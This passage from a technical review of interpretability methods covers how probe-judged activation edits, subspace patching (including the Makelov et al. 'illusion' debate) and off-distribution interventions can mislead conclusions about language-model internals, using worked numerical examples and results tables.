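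Canby and colleagues themselves cite this problem to explain the low scores for erasure. INLP has a completeness of 0.33 and AlterRep has 1.00, although both use the same classifiers. Every noun in these English sentences is singular or plural, so no input produces an activation for a subject without number. A judging probe therefore has no training examples that would teach it to output 50% for such an activation. They attribute the low completeness to the idea of erasing a property, rather than to flaws in INLP or RLACE.

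The same concern applies to high scores, which they treat as less of a problem. A linear probe's output probability keeps rising toward 1 as an activation moves along the probe's weight vector, even well beyond the natural activations, so edits that overshoot get higher completeness scores. In the example, moving the black piece from (1, 1) to (10, 10) raises all three probabilities from 0.98 to almost exactly 1.

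AlterRep's score may be an example of this. Its average completeness was 1.0000. The judging probe misreads about 0.6% of natural activations, so natural activations with the target grammatical number would average slightly less than 1. Activations that AlterRep edits to be plural therefore score as more plural than those of real plural subjects.

Selectivity is uncertain in the same way. A gradient edit might preserve the grammatical number of "keys" but move the activation to a region where the judging probe misreads it. This would lower the selectivity score even though the model had lost nothing. Both scores can also be perfect when an edit breaks the later computation, if it moves the activation in a direction that neither judging probe reads.

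Canby and colleagues repeated the evaluation with linear judging probes and found the same ranking of methods at each layer. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one kind of probe. But both kinds were trained on the same natural activations, so they could still extrapolate in similar ways.

### A newer test on larger models

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same scores to two models that predict the next word, Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, but did not test erasure methods. The table gives reliability on sentences from the collection that Canby and colleagues used.

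| Method | Llama-3-8B | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| AlterRep | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Margin edit, without a probe | 0.87 | 0.89 |

In the final layer, AlterRep did better than gradient edits in Llama but worse in Pythia, where its selectivity was only 0.32. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the model, even for the same kind of sentence.

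The margin edit is Khorasani and colleagues' own method. It follows the gradient of the model's output, rather than a probe's, to raise the score of the wanted word, such as "are", relative to the original word, such as "is". In the final layer, the direction is the difference between the two words' output weights. Using the output gradient avoids the risk of editing a copy of the information that the model does not use.

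It also makes the edit unsuitable for testing whether the model uses grammatical number. The edit is designed to make "are" more probable, so it would succeed even in a model with no representation of number. Its high reliability shows that the judging probe's reading of number changes along with the verb, while the reading of the other property mostly does not. The edit is useful for controlling a model's output, but it is weaker evidence about what the model represents than the lower-scoring edits, which change the probe's reading without necessarily changing the model's output.

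Khorasani and colleagues also trained their judging probes only on unedited activations, so the scores have the same weakness as before. With little computation, researchers could train many judging probes from different random starting weights and compare their readings of the same edited activation. In the two-dimensional example, the three probes would disagree. Disagreement would show that the reading is unreliable, but agreement would be less conclusive, because probes with the same design and training data may share errors. Grammatical number allows a more direct check, because changing "boy" to "boys" in the sentence produces a real activation for the target value. Researchers could compare the edited activation with the real one, as well as the judging probe's readings of both.

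## A subspace edit that works through a direction the data never varies

Researchers train a probe to detect a property without using any information about the model's behavior. They can also search for a direction by its effect, keeping whichever one changes the model's predictions as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this search can succeed by combining two directions, neither of which changes the predictions alone. One varies with the property but doesn't affect the output, and the other could affect the output but stays constant on real inputs.

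### Patching along one direction

In ordinary activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. Suppose they copy an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in", and the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome". The copied activation then probably carries information about the landmark.

Subspace patching copies only the component along a chosen direction v of length 1:

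x′ = x_target + ((x_source − x_target)·v)v

The patch leaves the part of the target's activation perpendicular to v unchanged. The two inputs determine the patch's size, whereas an added vector needs a chosen scale. A real input produced the new component along v, but that component may never occur together with the rest of the target's activation, as with the edit to (1, −1) in the two-dimensional example.

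### Two directions that do nothing alone

Let d and m be orthogonal unit vectors. Activations vary along d with the property of interest, but changes along d don't affect later layers, so d lies in the behavioural null-space. A change along m would affect later layers, but the activations for real inputs all have the same component along m. Makelov and colleagues call d disconnected and m dormant.

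Suppose the source exceeds the target by Δ along d, and patch along v = (d + m)/√2. The two activations have the same component along m, so

(x_source − x_target)·v = Δ/√2

x′ − x_target = (Δ/√2)v = (Δ/2)(d + m)

With Δ = 4, the patch moves the activation by 2 along d, which has no effect, and by 2 along m, a direction in which no input moves it. The table compares this patch with others for the case where the two activations differ only along d.

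| Patch | Change along d | Change along m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 4 | 0 | Unchanged |
| m | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Whole activation | 4 | 0 | Unchanged |
| (d + m)/√2 | 2 | 2 | Changed |
| (d − m)/√2 | 2 | −2 | Changed the opposite way |

The mixed direction v turns a difference along d into movement along m. If v makes an angle α with d, the movement along m is Δ sin α cos α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the strongest effect will therefore tend towards an equal mixture of d and m.

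Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Here h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the input to the output. Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5, although h₃ is still 1.

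### Choosing the right name

Their main test on a real model uses GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had previously found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to select the other name.

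The MLP of layer 8 sits between these two groups. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP, which made it a good place to look for a misleading direction. It computes 3,072 hidden numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. The matrix therefore maps at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation to zero, so there are many possible disconnected directions.

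Makelov and colleagues found their directions with Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust v until patching along it has the intended effect, which here was to make the model behave as if the names were in the source's order. They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then tested both with new names, objects and places in a new sentence template.

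They split each direction into a disconnected part and a remainder, then patched along each separately. For the MLP, the disconnected part is what the output matrix maps to zero. Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later layer, so there they used the part that does not affect three of the name-selecting heads.

The unedited model favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. For each patch, the table gives the average percentage of this advantage that the patch removed, measured in log odds, and the percentage of answers that changed to the wrong name. Removing 100% makes the two names equally likely.

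| Patch | MLP: advantage removed | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: advantage removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Remainder only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP results resemble the derivation. Patching the two parts separately removes 0% and 13.5% of the advantage, but patching them together removes 46.7%. The 13.5% comes from the remainder, so that part isn't completely dormant. Patching the whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The two parts have lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the 0.71 each would have in an equal mixture.

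In the residual stream, most of the effect remains without the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues also found that only the heads Wang and colleagues had identified write differently to this direction depending on the order of the names. DAS can therefore find a direction that the model uses, but a change in the output is not enough to tell such a direction from a misleading one.

Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search in an MLP with random weights, scaled to produce outputs of the usual size. They added the effect of the patch to the real MLP's output, so the rest of the model still worked normally. The direction they found removed even more of the advantage than the one from the trained MLP. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the original direction reflects the MLP's position in the network and not anything it has learned about names. The problem also occurred with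 a larger subspace. Patching 100 dimensions of the trained MLP removed 62% of the advantage, but only 17% when they separated the disconnected parts from the rest.

### Changing a fact

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in how the larger GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, they trained a direction in the MLP activation at the subject's last token. Patching along this direction often made the model give the other fact's answer. The effect largely disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole MLP activation.

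This also bears on methods that edit facts by changing a model's weights. Hase and colleagues found that one such method, ROME, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with edits along a single direction, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. The approximations failed almost completely when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. A successful weight edit may therefore create a new route to the answer and so not show where the model stored the original fact.

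### Whether a trained probe would find such a direction

DAS can find these mixed directions because its objective rewards the intended change in the output, regardless of how the patch produces it. Probe training doesn't reward that change, because it uses only activations and labels, and a constant component along m contains no information about the label.

Subtracting the average activation of one class from that of another gives a direction with no component along m, because both averages have the same value along m. A trained linear probe may keep a small component along m from its random starting weights, as in the two-dimensional example. With hundreds of dimensions, this component is usually tiny, and a penalty on large weights shrinks it further.

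Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that patching along the difference between class averages, or along the direction of a heavily penalised probe, has the same average effect as patching the whole activation. They assume that the property always shifts the activation along the same line and that the output responds approximately linearly. Under these assumptions, if patching the whole activation has no average effect, patching along either direction has none either.

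A probe is less safe when m varies slightly with the property. Suppose the class means differ by 4 along d, with a standard deviation of 2 within each class, and by 0.1 along m, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both directions separate the classes equally well. If d and m vary independently within each class, linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, weights each direction by the difference in means divided by the variance. The weights are 4/4 = 1 for d and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for m, so the probe's direction is almost entirely m.

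Patching along this direction between two average activations moves m by 0.2, twice the natural difference. Adding a vector of length 4 moves it by about 4, or 40 times the natural difference. An added vector can be riskier than a subspace patch along the same direction because its length doesn't depend on how much real activations vary.

Researchers who use probes also select partly by behaviour when they keep the layers and scales that work best, as Karvonen and Nanda did. But they choose only a few numbers this way instead of hundreds of weights, so they are much less likely to find a mixed direction by accident.

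### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". Their strongest argument is that explanations everyone accepts can also meet the definition. In the small example network, both sides agree that h₃ carries the signal. But the output, 2h₂ + h₃, ignores any change along (0, −1, 2), so even the direction of h₃ has a disconnected part:

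(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first part has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching from 5 into 1 with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Four-fifths of the effect therefore depends on the disconnected first part, so by this test h₃ is an illusion too.

The figure of 1.8 depends on using the second part at its original length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues rescaled each part to length 1 in their experiments, and with that rescaling the output is 5, the full effect. But rescaling also gives the full effect for the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2. Without rescaling, the second part keeps 20% of the effect for h₃ and 40% for the illusory direction. Neither version of the test identifies h₃ as the genuine direction, so the objection still holds with rescaling.

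Makelov and colleagues had made a similar point themselves. Rotating the axes of the hidden layer gives the mixed direction the role of h₃, so the distinction in this network is artificial. They argue that a comparable rotation in a real model would have to mix the MLP's hidden activation with the residual stream, and that these components have different functions.

Wu and colleagues also argue, more generally, that nothing prevents real activations from varying in directions that the next weights ignore. A representation that the model uses will therefore usually have a disconnected part, and a patch that depends on this part may reveal something true about the network's geometry.

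Wu and colleagues also argue that the observed cases reflect how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, changing about 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and regard 4% as a failure to find anything. They add that log odds can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed half the name's advantage without noticeably changing the model's behaviour.

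The advantage starts much larger in the name task than in this last example. Removing 46.7% of the name task's advantage lowers typical odds from about 33 to 1 down to about 6 to 1. This rarely changes the answer, but it is still a considerable effect for one direction in one component. The test with random weights is also hard to reconcile with their view, because we cannot learn what the trained MLP has learned from a direction that works in a random MLP.

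Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return one particular answer. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could do this but few would work for other facts. The name task largely avoids this problem because the test sentences were new.

The exchange did not settle what should count as an illusion, but it showed that a successful patch along a learned direction does not establish that the unedited model uses that direction. Finding that part of the direction is disconnected does not rule this out either. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out, as in the last two rows of the derivation's table. They consider this unlikely, partly because their argument predicts a misleading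 direction in almost every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all these MLPs contained real signals that cancel.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the illusion is an extreme case of a more common pattern, in which patching one part of an activation has a larger effect than patching the whole. When the output responds approximately linearly, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole, so one part can have a larger effect only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the derivation, patching along (d + m)/√2 moves m by 2 and patching along (d − m)/√2 moves it by −2, for a total of 0.

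How far it can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between the activation's average change and the direction to which the output responds:

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

When the direction along which the data varies and the direction that affects the output are 60 degrees apart, patching along the best single direction has 1.5 times the effect of patching the whole activation. At 80 degrees, it has 3.4 times the effect. At 90 degrees, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along a mix of the two directions still does, which is the case Makelov and colleagues described. The best direction always lies halfway between the two, and an objective that rewards larger effects pushes the search towards it.

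Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 language models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction in the final activation changed the prediction for movie reviews three times as much as replacing the whole input did. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead of rewarding a larger effect, most of the excess disappeared across the models.

The same comparison raises a small doubt about the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. In the residual stream, editing that direction removed 140.7% of the model's advantage, while editing the whole activation removed 123.6%. Some of the direction's effect may therefore also come from the search objective, even though the model appears to use most of the direction.

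Later studies have added controls for patches that work without finding a real mechanism. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports the effect of a learned subspace only as the margin above a random subspace and a baseline for leaked information. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in a layer with random weights. This is a stricter control than a random subspace because it gives the search the same opportunity to succeed by accident.

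### Combining directions that the model does use

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. A search can combine any direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. In the language model Pythia-1b, they made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have. They needed a slightly more flexible version of DAS, which can stretch and skew two of the dimensions it finds as well as rotate them.

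Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible-looking case in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. They learned a variable that seemed to encode whether to carry a one, and patching it changed the tens digit as expected. But erasing the two dimensions that contained it lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after erasing random pairs of dimensions. The model can apparently add without this variable, although they note that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

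Such a patch may produce an activation in a region that the model reaches on other inputs, so measuring its distance from natural activations in general could miss the problem. Grant and colleagues' stricter method, which compares the patched activation only with natural activations for the intended value of the property, might detect it.

Sutter and colleagues speculate that a linear probe could cause a similar problem if its direction happened to steer an unrelated output. Such a coincidence could explain the success of a single edit that changes a single behaviour. It is much less likely to explain the edits to Othello-GPT, because it would have to recur across many squares and produce the correct legal moves each time.

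## Measuring how far edits stray, and when straying matters

Grant and colleagues measured three common kinds of edit and found that all three move activations farther from natural ones than natural variation alone would explain. They also built a network small enough to check by hand, in which an edit produces the expected answer through a unit that no real input activates. But an edit can move activations far from natural ones without affecting an experiment's conclusion, so distance alone is not enough to judge whether the experiment is sound.

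### How to measure the distance

The earth mover's distance compares a set of edited activations with an equally large set of natural ones. It pairs each edited activation ĥ with a natural one h, choosing the pairs that make the average distance as small as possible:

EMD = min over pairings of (1/N) Σ ‖h − ĥ‖

In the two-dimensional example, natural activations have the form (t, t). Suppose we flip the sign of the first coordinate in the activations for two white pieces, changing (−0.5, −0.5) and (−1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5) and (1, −1). The activations for real black pieces are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). The best pairing matches each edited activation with the black-piece activation that has the same first coordinate. The distances are 1 and 2, so the earth mover's distance is their average, 1.5.

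An average can hide a few very bad edits, so researchers also score each edited activation separately. To compute the local PCA distance, they take the natural activations nearest to the edited one, fit a flat surface that captures at least 95% of their variation, and measure the perpendicular distance from this surface to the edited activation. In the example, the surface is the line x₁ = x₂, so (1, −1) has a local PCA distance of 1.41.

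The fitted surface extends indefinitely, so an activation can lie on it and still be far from every natural activation. For example, the point (10, 10) has a local PCA distance of 0, although the nearest natural activation is 12.7 away. This is a serious limitation when testing added vectors, because they can easily push an activation too far in a direction along which natural activations vary.

A density score does detect overshooting. It centres a bell-shaped bump of width w on each of n natural activations, adds the bumps together and takes the negative logarithm of the result:

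score(x) = −log[(1/(n·wᴰ)) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2w²)]

Here D is the number of dimensions. A high score means natural activations are rare near x. The score depends on the chosen width. With hundreds of dimensions, even a large sample leaves most of the space empty.

Two samples of natural activations differ from each other, so the distance between edited activations and a natural sample needs a baseline. Grant and colleagues matched each edited activation with a natural one that it was supposed to imitate, then measured how far the matched activations lay from the natural sample. Only a distance above this baseline is evidence that the edit left the natural distribution.

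### Three kinds of edit

The first kind of edit adds a mean-difference vector, which is the average activation in one condition minus the average in another. For this kind, Grant and colleagues repeated an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how language models link entities to their attributes. The second kind is reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and the third is patching along a subspace learned by Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search.

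| Kind of edit | Model | Natural activation to imitate | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all layers | The entity or attribute that the vector should produce | 100 contexts, four positions each |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | The activation before reconstruction | 2,000 activations |
| Aligned-subspace patch | A 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama | An activation with the intended values | 1,000 activations |

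The earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations exceeded the baseline in all three cases, even though mean-difference vectors and aligned-subspace patches change behaviour as intended with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues stress that this does not invalidate the methods or their conclusions. They also found that the distance did not always agree with how separate the two sets of activations looked when plotted, which is a reason to report more than one measure.

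Converting an activation into the autoencoder's features and back was enough to move it, even though the researchers did not change any features. The conversion can still leave the behaviour under study intact. In the maze networks, it did not change the path.

Grant and colleagues did not measure any edits made to a world representation through a board probe. Mean-difference vectors are the closest of the three to the vectors added in the Othello and chess experiments, so those experiments' edits probably also moved activations off-distribution to some extent. The distance could still be very different, because the Othello and chess edits used other scales and often changed several layers at once.

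### Why swapping coordinates creates new combinations

When researchers copy individual coordinates between activations, some of the results will unavoidably fall outside the natural distribution. Suppose the natural activations of one class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The source lies at the right edge, at (r, 0), and the target lies at the top, at (0, r). Copying the source's first coordinate into the target gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because its distance from the centre is r√2 ≈ 1.41r.

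Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape of activation set, swapping coordinate values between members can produce an activation outside the set. A set is closed under these swaps only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. Any such combination can be built by starting with a member that has the right first value, copying in the second value from another member, then the third, and so on. If every swap stays within the set, the final combination must belong to it.

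If swapping coordinates between any two activations in a set always gives activations in the same set, the set contains every combination of its coordinates' possible values, as a regular grid does. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. A ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box contains some pair of activations whose swap lands outside it.

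The theorem guarantees that such pairs exist, but not that they are common. If we choose both points uniformly at random from the disc, about 9.5% of swaps end outside it. If natural activations all lie on the line x₁ = x₂, nearly every swap leaves the line.

The same reasoning applies to directions that are not coordinate axes, because we can rotate the axes to match them. For example, Othello-GPT has directions for a disc's owner and for whether the disc has just changed colour, and some combinations of the two never occur in a game.

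A swap of this kind can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a layer classifies an activation by the sign of

y = x₁ − x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₄

On natural activations, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so they cancel and only x₃ and x₄ affect y. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only x₂ from the second activation into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y = −1. This is the same output as the second activation's, even though x₃ and x₄ have not changed.

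Both x₁ and x₂ vary across real inputs, unlike the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' example. Each value in the edited activation is natural on its own. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

### A network to check by hand

Their example of a hidden pathway uses activations with four numbers, three hidden units and a score s:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

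u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

s = u₁ + u₂ + u₃

The network predicts class A if s is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two possible activations. The average for class A is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average for class B is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the mean-difference vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Values | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
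| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes both predictions from B to A, as intended. In case 1 it does so entirely through u₃, which is zero for all four natural activations. The usual units for class A, u₁ and u₂, stay at zero. If we switch off u₃, the score falls to 0 and the prediction returns to B.

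In case 2 the edit activates u₁, which also responds to real class-A inputs, and the hidden pathway u₃ plays no part. But u₁ is active here only because of x₄, which is always zero in class A. The first two coordinates contribute 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5, which cancels the bias of −0.5, and x₄ contributes the remaining 0.25. The original class-B activation had x₄ = 1, and the edit removed only half of it.

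Grant and colleagues conclude that the vector changes the decision only by activating an off-manifold circuit. This is right for case 1 but not for case 2, where the three hidden units have exactly the same values as for a real class-A input. As one safeguard, they suggest auditing which ReLU units are active after an edit, which would reveal the problem in case 1 but miss it in case 2.

Adding (1, 0, 0, 0) turns case 1 of class B into exactly case 1 of class A, and adding (0, 1, 0, −1) does the same for case 2. The mean-difference vector is the average of these two, so it turns neither class-B activation into a real class-A activation. A vector added to change a disc's colour could have a similar problem if the network represents that disc differently in different kinds of position.

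### Projecting the edited activation back

Grant and colleagues propose, as both a remedy and a test, moving the edited activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, which contains the class's natural activations and all weighted averages of them. They report that after this projection u₃ becomes silent and the network no longer predicts A, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from the departure from natural activations. Training a generative model to correct edited activations is a more flexible remedy of the same kind.

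The calculation is correct, but the inference is weak. The convex hull of class A is the line segment of points (t, 1 − t, 1, 0), with t from 0 to 1. Both edited activations have the same nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). At that point, u₁ = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, u₂ = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and u₃ = 1 − 1 = 0, so the score is 0.

That point is the average of class A, which no input produces. It is also the only point on the segment that the network does not classify as A. Along the segment, the score is

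s = 0.5 − t when t ≤ 0.5

s = 0.5t − 0.25 when t ≥ 0.5

The score is 0.1 at t = 0.4 and 0.05 at t = 0.6, and at both points the network predicts A through its usual units. The projection therefore lands at the only point where an activation inside the hull fails.

The flip could fail because the projection removed the hidden pathway or because it landed on this unusual average, so the failure does not by itself show what caused the original effect. In case 2, the flip fails even though u₃ was already inactive before the projection. Switching off u₃ without moving the activation is a clearer test. It reverses the prediction in case 1 and changes nothing in case 2.

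The example also shows that a convex hull can approximate the natural activations poorly. The hull includes the space between the two cases of class A, and later layers may respond differently to points there than to either real case. Grant and colleagues say that projecting onto a local PCA surface is equivalent here, and it does give the same point.

### When a departure is harmless

Often, some changes to a later layer's input don't affect its output. Suppose the layer computes Wx, where W has rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to any activation x leaves both outputs the same, because the two contributions cancel. This change lies in the null-space of W, the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0.

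The behavioural null-space extends this idea to any computation ψ, which may include every remaining layer of the network. For a set of activations X, it contains the changes v for which

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

Whether a change lies in the behavioural null-space depends on the choice of X. In the four-number network, subtracting 0.5 from x₄ leaves the score at 0 for both natural class-B activations, so the change lies in the behavioural null-space when X contains only class B. If X also includes class A, the change is outside the null-space, because the class-A scores rise from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1.

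Some departures are harmless even though the later layers use the edited property. Grant and colleagues describe a quantity b that affects behaviour only through its sign, while its size varies with another quantity a. Suppose one input gives a = 1 and b = 1, and another gives a = 5 and b = 5. Copying b = 1 into the second activation creates a combination, a = 5 and b = 1, that does not occur naturally. The behaviour correctly stays the same because b is still positive. The experiment is still a valid test of whether later layers depend on the sign of b.

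A practical test based on the behavioural null-space starts by projecting an edited activation onto the local PCA surface of the target class. The difference between the activation and its projection, v, is then added to many natural activations. If the largest resulting change in the output stays below a chosen tolerance, the departure counts as harmless.

This test labels both departures in the four-number network harmful, provided that the natural activations include both classes. In case 1, the difference v subtracts 0.5 from x₄. If we had tested only on class B, we would have called this difference harmless, even though it activates u₃ in the edited activation. Grant and colleagues warn that the test is only approximate.

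*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, simplifies the test further. It fits a Gaussian to each component's natural activations and flags an edited activation if its Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian is greater than 2. This distance scales each direction by its natural variation. The library labels a flagged edit pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in the model's output, and harmless otherwise.

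This rule cannot distinguish an edit that activates a hidden pathway from one that changes a feature the layer uses. In the two-dimensional example, it would classify the edit to (1, −1) as pernicious even if the layer uses x₁. The threshold also looks too low. A typical activation drawn from a Gaussian in 512 dimensions has a Mahalanobis distance of about √512 ≈ 23, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost every natural activation unless the library rescales the distance.

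### Why harm depends on the claim

Adding (1, 1) to the input of the matrix W leaves the output unchanged, so the edit doesn't affect claims about the output as a whole. But in the first row, the first term rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, so a researcher measuring how much each coordinate contributes would get different answers before and after the edit.

In slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Grant and colleagues illustrate the same dependence by contrasting the claim that researchers have found *a* computational pathway that does something with the claim that they have found *the* pathway that does it. The edit in case 1 of the four-number network supports the first claim, because u₃ can make the network predict A, but not the second, because real class-A inputs never use u₃.

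In case 2, a researcher can correctly claim that u₁ can produce a prediction of A, and this claim also describes how the network treats one kind of real input. The researcher would be wrong to claim that the first two coordinates of the edited activation are sufficient, because the prediction also needs the leftover value in x₄. Whether this departure is harmful therefore depends on which claim the researcher makes.

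An edit may even be useful because it lies in the behavioural null-space. To test whether later layers ignore a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and check whether this has any effect. Grant and colleagues therefore do not think that anyone could list all harmless departures in advance without first deciding which claims matter.

### Changes that appear only in another context

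A departure can have no visible effect in one context and change the output in another. Grant and colleagues call these dormant behavioural changes. They extend the four-number network with a third class, C, and a context value c that comes from elsewhere in the network. The new scores are

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + c − 1

The network predicts the class with the highest score, choosing the earlier letter if there is a tie. After the edit in case 1 of class B, u₃ is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network then predicts A, as intended, if c is at most 0.75, and C if c is higher.

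In this example, natural activations lead to a prediction of C only when c is greater than 1.25. The edited network also predicts C when c is between 0.75 and 1.25, which the unedited network never does. An experiment in which c stayed below 0.75 would not reveal this. The edit in case 2 has no such side effect, because its hidden units match those of a real class-A activation.

Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any departure outside the null-space and testing edits in varied contexts. Researchers can't test every context, but Grant and colleagues think large evaluation sets will be enough for many practical purposes. The Othello-GPT edits have an advantage here because they worked on many different boards, although those tests don't show whether the network would continue to play normally several moves after an edit.

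### Training edits to stay closer

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the distance by changing how they learn the subspace to patch. They adapted the counterfactual latent loss from *Model Alignment Search* (2025), which used it to align two networks when researchers can't intervene on one of them, as with a biological brain.

The idea is to give each edit a natural target. If a patch should produce an activation with a particular combination of values, the researchers collect natural activations with those values and average them. The loss then penalises the edited activation ĥ for differing from this average h_CL in position and direction:

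L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

They weighted this loss by ε and added it to the usual DAS loss, which rewards the intended change in behaviour. They first tested it on the language model that performs a price-tagging task in the Boundless DAS experiment. The dataset contained few natural activations with exactly the required values, so they generated new inputs to produce more. Small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without making the patches less accurate.

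In a second test, they modified the loss to apply only to the subspaces that carry the relevant properties. They generated activations for ten classes, arranged in a grid with two values of one feature and five of the other. Each activation also contained 16 dimensions of noise. They trained a small network to identify the class, then learned a subspace using either the behavioural loss or the modified counterfactual latent loss.

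| Training loss for the subspace | Distance along the two features | Accuracy after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| Counterfactual latent | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

The distance fell by 78% and accuracy stayed nearly the same. The shorter distance is unsurprising, since the new loss directly rewards closeness to natural averages. The accuracy is more informative because this loss never uses the network's predictions, so unlike the search that produced Makelov and colleagues' misleading directions, it doesn't reward finding a hidden pathway.

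The averaged target can be a poor choice when it combines different cases. In the four-number network, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the one point on class A's hull that the network does not classify as A. Averaging each case separately would avoid this, but the researchers would have to know that the cases exist and label them.

Grant and colleagues also tested whether the learned subspaces transfer to new classes. They divided eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one, learned a subspace on one group, and tested it on the other. The counterfactual latent loss did better than the behavioural loss. Across 30 training runs, distance in training predicted accuracy on the new classes with R² = 0.73, which means that a straight line explains 73% of the variation in accuracy. The fitted line is

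accuracy = 0.9885 − 0.3424 × distance

An increase of 0.1 in distance therefore goes with a fall of about 3.4 percentage points in accuracy. But the runs used three combinations of losses, so the choice of losses may have changed both distance and accuracy without one causing the other. The errors around the line are also strongly skewed, which suggests that a few poor runs could strongly influence the fit.

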